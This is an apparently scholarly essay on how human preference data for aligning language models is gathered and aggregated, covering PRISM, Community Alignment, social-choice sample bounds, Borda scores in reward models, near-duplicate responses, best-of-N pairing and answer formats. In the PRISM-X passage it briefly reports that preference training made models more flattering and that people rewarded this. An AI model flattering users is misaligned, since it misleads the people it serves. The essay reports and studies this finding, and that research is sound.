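In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues set out to measure how much it matters whose preferences are collected. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then had conversations with language models, 8,011 in total across 21 models. Participants wrote their own opening message, saw responses from up to four models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating came with a detailed profile of the person who gave it, which most preference data at the time lacked.

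The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform. They recruited 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US, matching each sample to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere to balance the sample across world regions. All participants were English-speaking adults, and the overall sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

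When Kirk and colleagues combined the ratings into a ranking, Cohere's Command model came first. It stayed first whether people talked about anything they liked, their values or something controversial. But the ranking changed with participants' region. Command fell by as many as four places in one region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama 2 model fell seven in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also gave quite different scores to the leading models.

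The researchers then simulated letting small groups choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a group from the UK or US sample, picked the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Some groups were 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from the whole national sample. Others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. The researchers measured average welfare, the mean benefit across a population, both by the average rating and by how often people picked the model as the best of those they saw.

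Small groups were more likely to pick a model with low average welfare. Restricting the group to one kind of person tended to harm the people it excluded. In the US, for example, the population as a whole fared worse when 100 men chose the model than when 100 people from the full sample did.

Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to make better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse choices for people who were not white. This may be because a uniform group from the majority identifies the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who checked only average welfare would conclude that excluding minorities had improved the data.

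No choice of respondents could have produced a model that suited everyone. When US participants compared the most popular model with three others, they chose it only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A representative sample can identify the best single compromise, but many people will still prefer another model.

These simulations chose between finished models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained new models on the PRISM ratings and brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, to compare them. Participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings to a generic one. A version that also adapted to each individual did only slightly better, so pooling data from a varied population gave these participants most of the benefit. However, training also made the models more flattering, and people rewarded this in short conversations.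 A better mix of respondents does not prevent this problem if they all tend to reward flattery.

### What later datasets changed

*PRISM* covered many countries thinly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses PRISM's data, describes the dataset as a step forward but not globally representative, with little coverage of the Global South. Later projects have made different trade-offs between breadth and depth.

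For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people from only the UK and the US to compare 28 models. They estimated how far each age, ethnic and political group departed from the overall preference, then weighted those departures by the groups' census shares, a correction called post-stratification. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. The sample had no quotas for education or income, and it came from Prolific, so everyone in it had chosen to do paid online tasks.

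*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from face-to-face surveys of values with nationally representative samples in 92 countries. Its first release uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. The surveys reach people whom crowd platforms miss, but the respondents never saw a chatbot's response. Language models generated about 500,000 comparisons from their survey answers, so the comparisons are guesses about what respondents would have chosen. Some information was lost in this step. In a test with five countries, a simple program could identify a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original answers and 78% of the time from the generated comparisons.

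### How many people and how many issues

Even a perfectly recruited sample covers only some people and some of the issues they might judge. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats both the people and the issues as samples. Each data point is the opinion of a person drawn at random from the population on a randomly drawn issue, with more important issues more likely to be drawn. A policy, such as a way for a chatbot to behave, gives an answer on every issue. Its score is the chance that a random person agrees with its answer on a random issue.

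A developer can only see a policy's score on the sample, and that score can mislead. If the developer searches through enough policies, one of them will probably fit the quirks of the people and issues in the sample. This is overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning, and Qiu uses the standard mathematics for it. For issues with two options, the main result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every available policy's score on the sample is within ε of its score in the population, provided that

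number of answers ≥ (c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant, and V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available policies are. It is the largest number of issues on which those policies could produce every possible pattern of answers. A chatbot that could only be "always blunt" or "always warm" would have a V of 1, while one that could adjust its manner separately for each of 50 topics would have a V of at least 50.

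The policy that scores best on the sample is then nearly as good as the best policy for the population. The chosen policy's population score is at most ε below its sample score. Its sample score is at least as high as that of the best policy for the population, whose sample score is at most ε below its population score. The total loss is at most 2ε. If the best policy agrees with 70% of the population's judgements and ε is 2 percentage points, the chosen policy agrees with at least 66%.

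The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so a billion people need no larger a sample than a million. Halving the allowed error ε requires slightly more than four times as many answers, and a more flexible model also requires more. Qiu leaves c unspecified, so the formula shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give an actual number. A simpler calculation gives a sense of scale. About 2,050 independent answers are enough to estimate one fixed policy's score to within 3 points with 95% confidence. Doing so for 21 policies at once, so that the developer can safely pick the best, takes about 3,740, and a large language model can behave in vastly more than 21 ways.

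The guarantee assumes that participants are a random sample of the whole population, not just of people willing to do online tasks, and that every answer is an independent draw. It also assumes that issues appear in proportion to their importance, whereas Kirk and colleagues deliberately steered many conversations towards values and controversy. Collecting more data that violates these assumptions will make the estimate more precise but won't make it correct.

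Because the score is an average, it may not show who benefits. A policy would score 60% whether it sided with the same 60% of people on every issue or agreed with each person on 60% of issues. A large sample also doesn't remove the conflict Arrow discovered between fairness conditions. Qiu proves similar impossibility results for samples when issues have three or more options.

### Counting people or counting answers

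The assumption that answers are independent often fails in real datasets, because some people contribute far more than others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, in which the median contributor completed 26 conversations and a few completed many more.

Suppose 100 people choose between warm and blunt responses, and each person always sticks to one style. Ten people give 100 answers each, and eight of them prefer the warm style. The other 90 give five answers each, and 36 of them prefer the warm style.

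| Group | People | Answers each | People for X | Answers for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent contributors | 10 | 100 | 8 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Occasional contributors | 90 | 5 | 36 | 180 of 450 |
| Total | 100 | | 44 of 100 (44%) | 980 of 1,450 (67.6%) |

The 1,450 answers contain only 100 independent opinions, one per person, and a tenth of the people supplied 69% of the answers. X wins by two to one if the developer pools the answers, but loses if the developer gives each person equal weight. To do that, the developer divides the weight of each answer by the number of answers its author gave, which requires records that show which answers came from the same person.

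Sana and colleagues call this "one person, one voice", and combine it with weights that correct for demographics. They used LEXIMIN to draw a panel of 145 PRISM participants who matched US adults on seven traits, including religion and education, and trained a model on the panel's comparisons alone. They trained a second model on data from all 1,394 available participants, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn for the panel. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data without weights, using 3,000 questions based on the public constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. The judge preferred the panel model 61.8% of the time and the weighted model 52.0% of the time.

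It is hard to say how much of this came from better representation. Sana and colleagues prove that averaging the panel method's training objective over every panel the lottery might draw gives the weighted method's objective, so representation alone does not readily explain why the panel did so much better. They trained on a single panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The weighted method both counted people instead of answers and corrected for demographics, so its small gain could come from either change. Although the panel matched US demographics, only 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's US sample.

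### Equal weight and expertise

Social choice theorists usually express equal treatment as anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if two people swap ballots. In an ordinary election, this rules out giving anyone extra votes. Qiu's framework builds in anonymity by treating people as interchangeable.

Anonymity gives less protection when some ballots contain more answers than others. In the example above, a frequent contributor who favours X could swap all 100 of her answers for the five answers of someone who favours the blunt style, and the pooled total would still be 980 for X. The pooled count therefore satisfies anonymity. But if the two swapped opinions and kept their numbers of answers, X would lose 95 answers. To treat people equally, a developer has to give each person's ballot the same total weight before applying the anonymity condition. Equal weighting gives people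 a reason to cheat, since someone who spread 100 answers over 20 accounts would count as 20 people. Conitzer and colleagues note that resistance to multiple accounts matters for online votes.

Giving each person equal weight is the natural choice when deciding how a chatbot should treat people who will all be affected by the result, because having time to answer 100 questions does not entitle someone to more influence. Giving each answer equal weight is easier to defend if the developer wants to improve the average conversation rather than serve the average person, and if the frequent contributors are also the frequent users. It is also harmless if people's answers differ only by random variation, because then it makes no difference who supplied them.

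Giving everyone's vote equal weight does not protect people who feel strongly. In every session that one OpenAI-funded team ran, a small group believed it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and majority votes produced outcomes that this group strongly opposed.

The case for unequal weight is strongest when a question has a correct answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that more experienced evaluators might count for more, and that evaluators who influence one another might not count as fully independent. They point to a weighted majority rule that Nitzan and Paroush discussed in 1982. If people make mistakes independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A doctor who is right 90% of the time about drug doses would get a weight of 2.2 and a layperson who is right 60% of the time a weight of 0.4, so the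 doctor would outweigh five such laypeople.

That calculation requires measuring how often people are right, which isn't possible for matters of taste or moral disagreement. Credentials can also be a poor guide, since people may have learned to recognize an antisemitic trope from experience rather than training. Many responses raise both questions with right answers and questions of taste or morality, and a developer can ask them separately. Doctors could judge whether a chatbot's advice about a drug is accurate, while patients, with equal votes, judge whether it is clear and kind. With a single vote on which response is better, the developer would have to either ignore the doctors' medical knowledge or give them extra say over how the chatbot speaks to patients.

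## Choosing which responses people compare

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the developer's model writes four secular replies, a religious respondent can still pick the kindest, but the developer will record only a preference for one secular reply over three others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* uses this example to explain how the candidate set, the responses generated for a prompt that respondents choose from, limits what a developer can learn. Asking more people does not help if the set lacks the response they want.

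### What people chose and what models wrote

This limit matters only if models leave out things that people want. To find out whether they do, the Community Alignment study surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast.

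For each prompt, people chose one of four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three from answers the model gave when told to vary the values it expressed. Two of these were at opposite ends of a scale of values, and the third was balanced.

For 70% of the prompts, the researchers used two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and diversity. Choosing the traditional or survival response scored 0, the balanced response 0.5, and the secular-rational or self-expression response 1. Each person's score was the average of their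 choices. People within every country differed widely on both scales, but the five countries were similar to one another.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and an AI judge placed the answers on the same scales. In English, almost all the models scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers leaned towards traditional and survival values.

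The gap between people and models is real, but the 41% figure probably exaggerates it. The other 59% of people did not necessarily dislike what the models wrote, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. This happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that end of the scale two of the four options. When they put the choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

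### Asking for responses that differ

Developers usually collect candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt. Raising the model's temperature setting makes its word choices more random, but this did not reliably broaden the range of values in the responses, because different words can express the same values. Even at a high temperature, sets of four responses included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time, averaged across models. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its replies with "Of course!"

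To fix this, the researchers had one model write all four responses together and told it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely. GPT-4o now offered the procrastinating user a chat in one reply, suggested five minutes of work in another, and said in a third that life isn't all about productivity. Across models, the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

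To test whether this helped training, the researchers prepared three versions of the candidate sets for prompts from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset. An AI judge stood in for a population that held a target value, choosing the response in each set that best expressed that value. The researchers then trained models on these choices, and the same judge compared each trained model with the original. A win rate of 50% means the model learned nothing about the target value.

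| Target value | One model, sampled separately | 21 models, sampled separately | One model, asked to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

These win rates are for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The researchers tried four methods on two sizes of model. In 31 of 32 combinations of value, method and size, the sets made by asking one model to vary its answers beat the sets collected from 21 models. In the exception, the smaller model received ten examples of survival-minded choices in its instructions instead of being trained on them.

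The same AI judge chose the responses and graded the results, so the experiment shows that varied sets make a consistent preference easier to learn, but not that people would like the trained models. The experiment also tested only two scales of values. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for deliberate variety is weaker than their evidence against ordinary sampling.

They then used the method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and at each turn people chose among four responses. In the first turn, three of these were deliberately varied and one was Llama's default, while in later turns all four were varied. Some conversations began with a prompt from the researchers and others with one the respondent wrote. The researchers told people to rely on their own opinions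 and not to consider what the company might value.

About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and people explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset shows how people disagree about the same responses, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt. However, Llama 3.3 wrote all the responses, so they vary only in ways that this model produces on request.

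Deliberately varying the responses lets people express preferences that would otherwise go unrecorded. It also changes how often people compare each pair of responses, which affects the scores a reward model learns for all of them.

### Why a reward model learns Borda scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that RLHF ranks responses by their Borda scores when every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. Halpern and colleagues give a version for pairs compared with unequal frequency and trace its central equation back to the mathematician Zermelo.

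Take a single prompt, and suppose that the developer has unlimited answers and the reward model can give each response any score r. For each comparison, the developer draws two responses independently, with a chance D(y) of drawing response y. These chances form the comparison distribution. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is its average success against a randomly drawn opponent z:

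Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) × P(y ≻ z)

If y is drawn against itself, the comparison counts as half a win. A response always ties with itself, so nobody has to judge this comparison, and including it doesn't affect training.

Write σ(t) for the logistic curve 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the reward model's predicted chance of y beating z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). Training minimizes the average penalty:

L = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) × D(z) × P(y ≻ z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

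The proof has three steps.

1. Raise r(y) slightly and consider only the comparisons between y and one opponent z. The penalty changes at a rate of D(y) × D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]. The penalty therefore falls as long as the model predicts fewer wins for y than people actually give it, and rises once the model predicts too many.
2. Add up these rates for all opponents. At the minimum, the total must be zero, since otherwise a small change to r(y) would reduce the penalty. Every term contains D(y), which cancels and leaves Σ_z D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) × P(y ≻ z). The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. In other words, the best-fitting model predicts each response's average success correctly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.
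3. The left-hand side is the value at t = r(y) of the function f(t) = Σ_z D(z) × σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with t. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the second step, the frequency of y cancels out of the equation for y, except through y's ties with itself. The frequency of each opponent remains, so the comparison distribution still affects the result. A response gains if the developer more often draws opponents that it beats easily.

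The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, its best-fitting score is infinite, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores. The two responses in each pair must be drawn independently, and correlated pairs can both break the theorem and reduce average welfare. If a developer first replaces the answers to each pair with the majority's choice, training leads to a different rule. A real reward model also cannot score each response freely, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, with this restriction, a model can rank a response below one that everyone likes less.

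### Changing the winner without changing anyone's mind

The user panicking about a presentation in the earlier example could get one of three replies. A is blunt, B is warm, and C is a rambling version of B. In a new hypothetical group of people, 55% want bluntness and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 45% want warmth and prefer even the rambling reply to the blunt one, so they rank them B, C, A.

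A majority of 55% prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. Everyone prefers B to C. Now let C make up a share c of the responses drawn for comparison, with A and B splitting the rest equally, so that each has a share of (1 − c)/2. The Borda scores are:

A: 0.5 × (1 − c)/2 + 0.55 × (1 − c)/2 + 0.55 × c = 0.525 + 0.025c

B: 0.45 × (1 − c)/2 + 0.5 × (1 − c)/2 + 1 × c = 0.475 + 0.525c

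A's score minus B's is therefore 0.05 − 0.5c. A leads if c is below 0.1, and B leads if c is above 0.1.

| Share of draws that are C | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.526 | 0.501 | 0.239 | A |
| 10% | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.253 | A and B tie |
| 20% | 0.530 | 0.580 | 0.280 | B |
| 33.3% | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.317 | B |

A developer will train a warm chatbot if its model often rambles and a blunt one if its model seldom does, even though people's views are the same in both cases and C never comes close to winning. Collecting more answers would not correct this, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues add that later training can magnify small differences between scores, so a narrow lead may have a large effect on the chatbot's behaviour.

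Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda score of a response y equals the share of drawn responses that a person likes less than y, counting ties as half, averaged over everyone. This explains the result. A person who ranks the replies A, B, C puts A ahead of B by (1 − c)/2, because nothing lies between them. A person who ranks them B, C, A puts B ahead of A by (1 + c)/2, because C lies between them. When C comes up often, the 45% therefore count as if they felt more strongly than the 55%.

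The number of responses a person ranks between two others is a crude measure of how strongly they prefer one to the other. It may be accurate for the people who want warmth, since they said they would accept a rambling reply to avoid a blunt one. However, the size of the effect depends on how often the model rambles, which is unrelated to how anyone feels about the responses.

A person's ranking can also hide large benefits. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of students lose one point of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain ten. The average student gains 1.2 points, but 80% of students prefer a reply that doesn't mention the grant to one that does. If those are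 the only two replies, the reward model will score the one without the grant higher.

No choice of the comparison distribution D is clearly neutral. If D matches how often the model already writes each response, a response's score is the chance that people prefer it to what the model would otherwise have given them, which is a sensible measure of improvement. But the score then depends on the model's existing tendencies, including the narrow range of values found in the Community Alignment study. Sampling each kind of response equally often reduces that dependence, but requires someone to decide how to divide responses into kinds.

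### Near-duplicate responses

This decision is hard to avoid with language models because they often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Each paraphrase is a separate response in the data, so an answer worded ten ways comes up ten times as often as an answer worded one way. This raises the scores of responses that usually beat that answer and lowers the scores of those that usually lose to it.

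*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three responses, here called X, Y and Z. People's answers are somewhat random, and 64% favour X over Y, 64% favour Y over Z, and 55% favour Z over X. When each pair is compared equally often, X has the highest Borda score. The researchers then add an exact copy of Z.

| | X | Y | Z | Copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
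| Before | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | |
| After | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Y overtakes X because Y usually beats Z, while X usually loses to Z. A voting rule is called independent of clones if its outcome does not change in this way when near-copies of an option are added. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count lacks this property. This could matter more in AI training than in elections, since a model can produce a hundred versions of an answer far more easily than a party can field a hundred similar candidates.

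A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose that when a new response is similar enough to an existing one, the two should receive almost the same score and all the other scores should barely change. They prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training does not meet this requirement.

Their repair weights each response by how different it is from the others. First, a program turns every response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position on a map. A response's weight is the share of the map that lies closer to it than to any other response. Training then multiplies each comparison's penalty by the weights of both responses.

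Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this on a square map with responses in three of its corners. The two responses in opposite corners each get a weight of 0.375, and the one between them gets 0.25. If a near-duplicate is added close to one of the opposite corners, it takes over most of the space around its neighbour, so it gets a weight of 0.395 and its neighbour drops to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original 0.375. The weights of the other two responses fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

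With these weights, the reward model ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which each opponent's weight replaces D(z). Adding paraphrases then has little effect, because they mostly split the weight that the answer they restate already had. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method passes their test if each person judges similar responses similarly.

The researchers also tried weighted training on a single request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of respondent, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions of romance scored highest on the original data, but descriptions of art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With weighted training, the scores hardly changed. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and say it doesn't show how often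 near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. Their theory also assumes that people compare every pair many times, but in practice people often see each response only once. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative.

The method depends on which embedding is used. If an embedding mainly reflects topic, a blunt reply and a warm reply about the same presentation may sit close together and share a single weight, even though the difference between them is what people disagree about. An embedding that reflects style would separate them, but might also separate two replies that give the same advice in different tones. Halpern and colleagues observe that the repair requires specifying which responses count as close instead of finding duplicates. The weights also depend on where the boundary of the embedding space is set, and a bizarre response far from all the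 others can get a large weight because nothing else is near it.

Even a reasonable map may not help when people care about a small difference between responses. In the earlier example, suppose the rambling reply C is right next to the warm reply B on the map, so that the two split half the weight and the blunt reply A has the other half. Without C, A would lead B by 0.525 to 0.475. With C, B leads A by 0.600 to 0.525. The guarantee does not apply because everyone clearly prefers B to C, even though the two look like near-duplicates. A developer could check for this by asking people to compare responses that are close on the map. If the answers are far from an even split, people see a difference that the map doesn't show.

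### Keeping only the best of several responses

So far, the developer has drawn both responses in a pair independently. Many developers instead use best-of-N sampling, in which they generate N responses, identify the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. This appeals to developers because it selects better responses, but better responses do not necessarily make comparisons more informative.

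Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such data. They assume that everyone shares one true ranking of the responses and that whoever picks the best never makes a mistake. They begin with a simpler case in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the model, not part of the batch. The learned score of response y is then

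r(y) = log(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) + constant

where P_base(y) is the chance that the model writes y, and P_best(y) is the chance that y is the best of N. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. If every individual response is rare, the formula is close to

r(y) ≈ (N − 1) × log F(y) + constant

The score rises with F(y), so the reward model learns the true order. But the gap between two scores depends on N and on what else the language model writes, and doesn't directly show how much better one response is. If one response is better than 90% of what the language model writes and another is better than 60%, their scores differ by (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.6). The reward model then gives the better one a 60% chance of being chosen when N is 2, 77% when N is 4, and 99.8% when N is 16. These percentages don't measure how much people agree about which response is better.

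In practice, both responses come from the same batch, so the better one wins every comparison. Training can then keep reducing the penalty by pushing scores further apart, so the size of the gaps depends on the limits the developer sets. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such limits, the result approaches the simpler case as N grows. The remaining error is at most proportional to 1/(N − 1) if the rejected response is chosen at random, and shrinks faster if it is the worst in the batch.

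Larger batches make the order of two responses easier to learn by widening the gap between their scores, but they also narrow the range of comparisons. The best response in a batch of 16 comes from the top tenth of the model's output 81% of the time, compared with 19% for a batch of two. The data then has many comparisons between excellent responses and others, but few between two mediocre ones. If the developer keeps only the best and worst responses, almost all the comparisons are between the top and bottom of the model's range.

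The better batch size N should therefore depend on how much data the developer can collect. In a simulation, large batches gave more accurate reward models when there were few comparisons. With about 8,000 or more, batches of two did at least as well, and with 131,072 they beat batches of eight by up to 10 percentage points. In a test on real prompts, with a separate reward model choosing between responses instead of people, 2,048 comparisons from batches of 16 worked as well as 8,192 from batches of two. With more data, smaller batches caught up with larger ones but did not outperform them.

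Pukdee and colleagues recommend large batches when human judgements are scarce. They suggest picking the best response in each batch through a knockout tournament, and count log₂ N comparisons for it, or four for a batch of 16. But four is the number of rounds. The tournament has 15 matches, so 2,048 batches of 16 would require 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the batches of two. Large batches save human effort if people can spot the best item at a glance, as they might with pictures, but probably not if they have to read 16 long answers.

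Developers can more selectively widen the gaps that matter most by changing what the model writes, because the gap between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality. For a safety task, which aims to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, Pukdee and colleagues suggest generating many mediocre responses that are flawed but not dangerous. In their experiment, adding lower-scoring responses improved accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. The evidence from mathematics is less clear. Pukdee and colleagues had recommended concentrating on nearly correct solutions, but accuracy rose when they removed medium-quality responses, which they attribute to the strength of the model that wrote the solutions.

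If everyone shares one ranking, adding responses that fall between two others can only widen the gap in favor of the one everyone prefers. When people disagree, these additions can determine which of the two wins, as the rambling reply did when it came between the warm and blunt ones. Choosing which responses to pair can then matter as much as choosing which to generate.

Suppose each person in that example sees all three replies. The 55% pick A as best and C as worst, while the 45% pick B as best and A as worst. A developer could turn their answers into pairs in several ways.

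| Pairs recorded | A against B | A against C | B against C | Reward model's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, equally often | A wins 55% | A wins 55% | B wins 100% | B |
| Best and a random other | A wins 55% | A wins 100% | B wins 100% | A |
| Best and worst | B wins 100% | A wins 100% | Never compared | B |

If the developer pairs each person's favourite with a random other response, C never wins, because it is nobody's favourite. A comes first, and the data doesn't show that 45% of people prefer C to A. If the developer instead pairs each person's favourite with their least favourite, A and B are compared only by people who rank B first and A last. B then appears to beat A unanimously, although most people prefer A. Someone who received only these pairs could not tell that anyone disagreed, so a developer who builds pairs this way should keep each person's full answer and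 a list of the responses they saw.

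## Choosing how people may answer

Even if a developer keeps every answer in full, the answers contain only what the question allowed people to express. Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah read two replies, a blunt one (A) and a warm one (B), and would rate them out of 7 as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6 | 5 |
| Eli | 5 | 4 |
| Farah | 1 | 7 |

If the developer asks which reply is better, A wins by two votes to one. If the developer asks for ratings and averages them, B wins by 5.3 to 4.0. If the developer asks which replies are acceptable, the result depends on people's thresholds. When everyone accepts replies they would rate 4 or higher, B wins by three approvals to two. When everyone's threshold is 5, Eli no longer accepts B, and the replies tie at two approvals each.

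In practice the format can also affect how people judge the replies, but here their opinions stay fixed.

### Seven ways to ask

RLHF usually relies on a forced choice, in which people say which of two responses is better. The developer records the two responses and the winner, so Dana's vote for A and Farah's vote for B count equally, although Dana sees a gap of one point and Farah a gap of six. Someone who finds the two responses equally good, or cannot compare them, still has to pick one, and that guess is recorded the same way as a firm choice.

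Letting people answer "neither" when they compare two responses means they don't have to guess, but "neither" can mean several things. The responses may be equally good, equally bad or too different to compare, or the person may not know enough to judge. The developer also has to decide how to count these answers. If four people choose A, two choose B and four choose neither, A has 60% support when each "neither" counts as half a vote for each side, and 67% when the developer drops them. Splitting the vote makes sense for someone who is indifferent, but less so for someone who couldn't judge. Offering "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers would let the developer treat them differently.

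In a graded choice, people say whether the better response is slightly or much better. The developer can record the answer as a number from −2, for B much better, to 2, for A much better. On this scale, if Dana and Eli find A slightly better and Farah finds B much better, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, a tie. B would win if "much better" counted as 3 and A would win if it counted as 1.5, and the answers don't determine the right number.

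Respondents can also pick the best of several responses, and the developer records the set and the winner. Picking the best of four settles three of the six possible pairs, because the winner beats each of the others, but the order of the other three remains unknown. A full ranking settles all six pairs but takes more effort. It also doesn't show how much better one response is than another, so a person who ranks the responses A, B, C may find B almost as good as A or almost as bad as C. Conitzer and colleagues mention letting people rank only a few of the alternatives.

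With approval, people choose which responses are acceptable, and the developer records a list of them. The list divides the responses into two groups but loses the order within each. Someone who approves of every response, or of none, has no effect on which one wins.

A numerical rating gives each response its own number. A developer can convert ratings into a ranking, possibly with ties, or into approvals by choosing a threshold. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest imprecise ratings, such as "between 7 and 9". These can be enough to determine the result. If Farah rated B between 5 and 7, B's average would lie between 4.7 and 5.3, above A's 4.0.

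| Format and question | What the developer records | Assumption | What it leaves out | Rules that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: "Which is better?" | The pair and the winner | The person can compare the two and prefers one | Strength, indifference, whether either is good | Majority vote, Borda count, Bradley-Terry training |
| Choice with tie or abstention: "Which is better, or neither?" | The pair, and a winner, a tie or a blank | People mean the same thing by "neither" | Strength, whether either is good | The same, once the developer decides how to count ties |
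| Graded choice: "Slightly or much better?" | The pair and a signed number | "Much better" means a similar gap to everyone | Whether either is good | The same, plus votes weighted by strength |
| Best of several: "Which is best?" | The set and the winner | The person can compare the whole set | Order of the rest, strength | Most votes |
| Ranking: "Put these in order" | An ordered list | The person can order the whole set | Gaps, and where acceptable responses end | Borda count, instant runoff, ranked pairs |
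| Approval: "Which are acceptable?" | A list of accepted responses | People share a threshold | Order within each group | Most approvals |
| Rating: "How good is each, from 1 to 7?" | A number for each response | People share a scale | Differences finer than the scale allows | Mean, median, and ranking rules that allow ties |

### When several responses are acceptable

A forced choice can make people appear to disagree when they would accept the same responses. Suppose three people are judging a chatbot's answers to the question of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. All three people accept both answers, but two lean towards 1957 and the third towards 1963. They would split two to one if they had to pick one answer, even though all three would approve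 both if they could mark every answer they accept.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether 20 Malaysian participants would accept more than one response to the same prompt. They based 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three language models each write a response to every prompt. Three participants judged each prompt, marking every response as acceptable or not and briefly explaining why. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others that most participants also accepted.

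The 79% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they judged, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Participants also accepted nearly two of the three responses per prompt on average, which is more informative because a forced choice would have let them name only one. Chua and colleagues didn't ask the same people to make forced choices, so we can only infer how much disagreement that format would have recorded.

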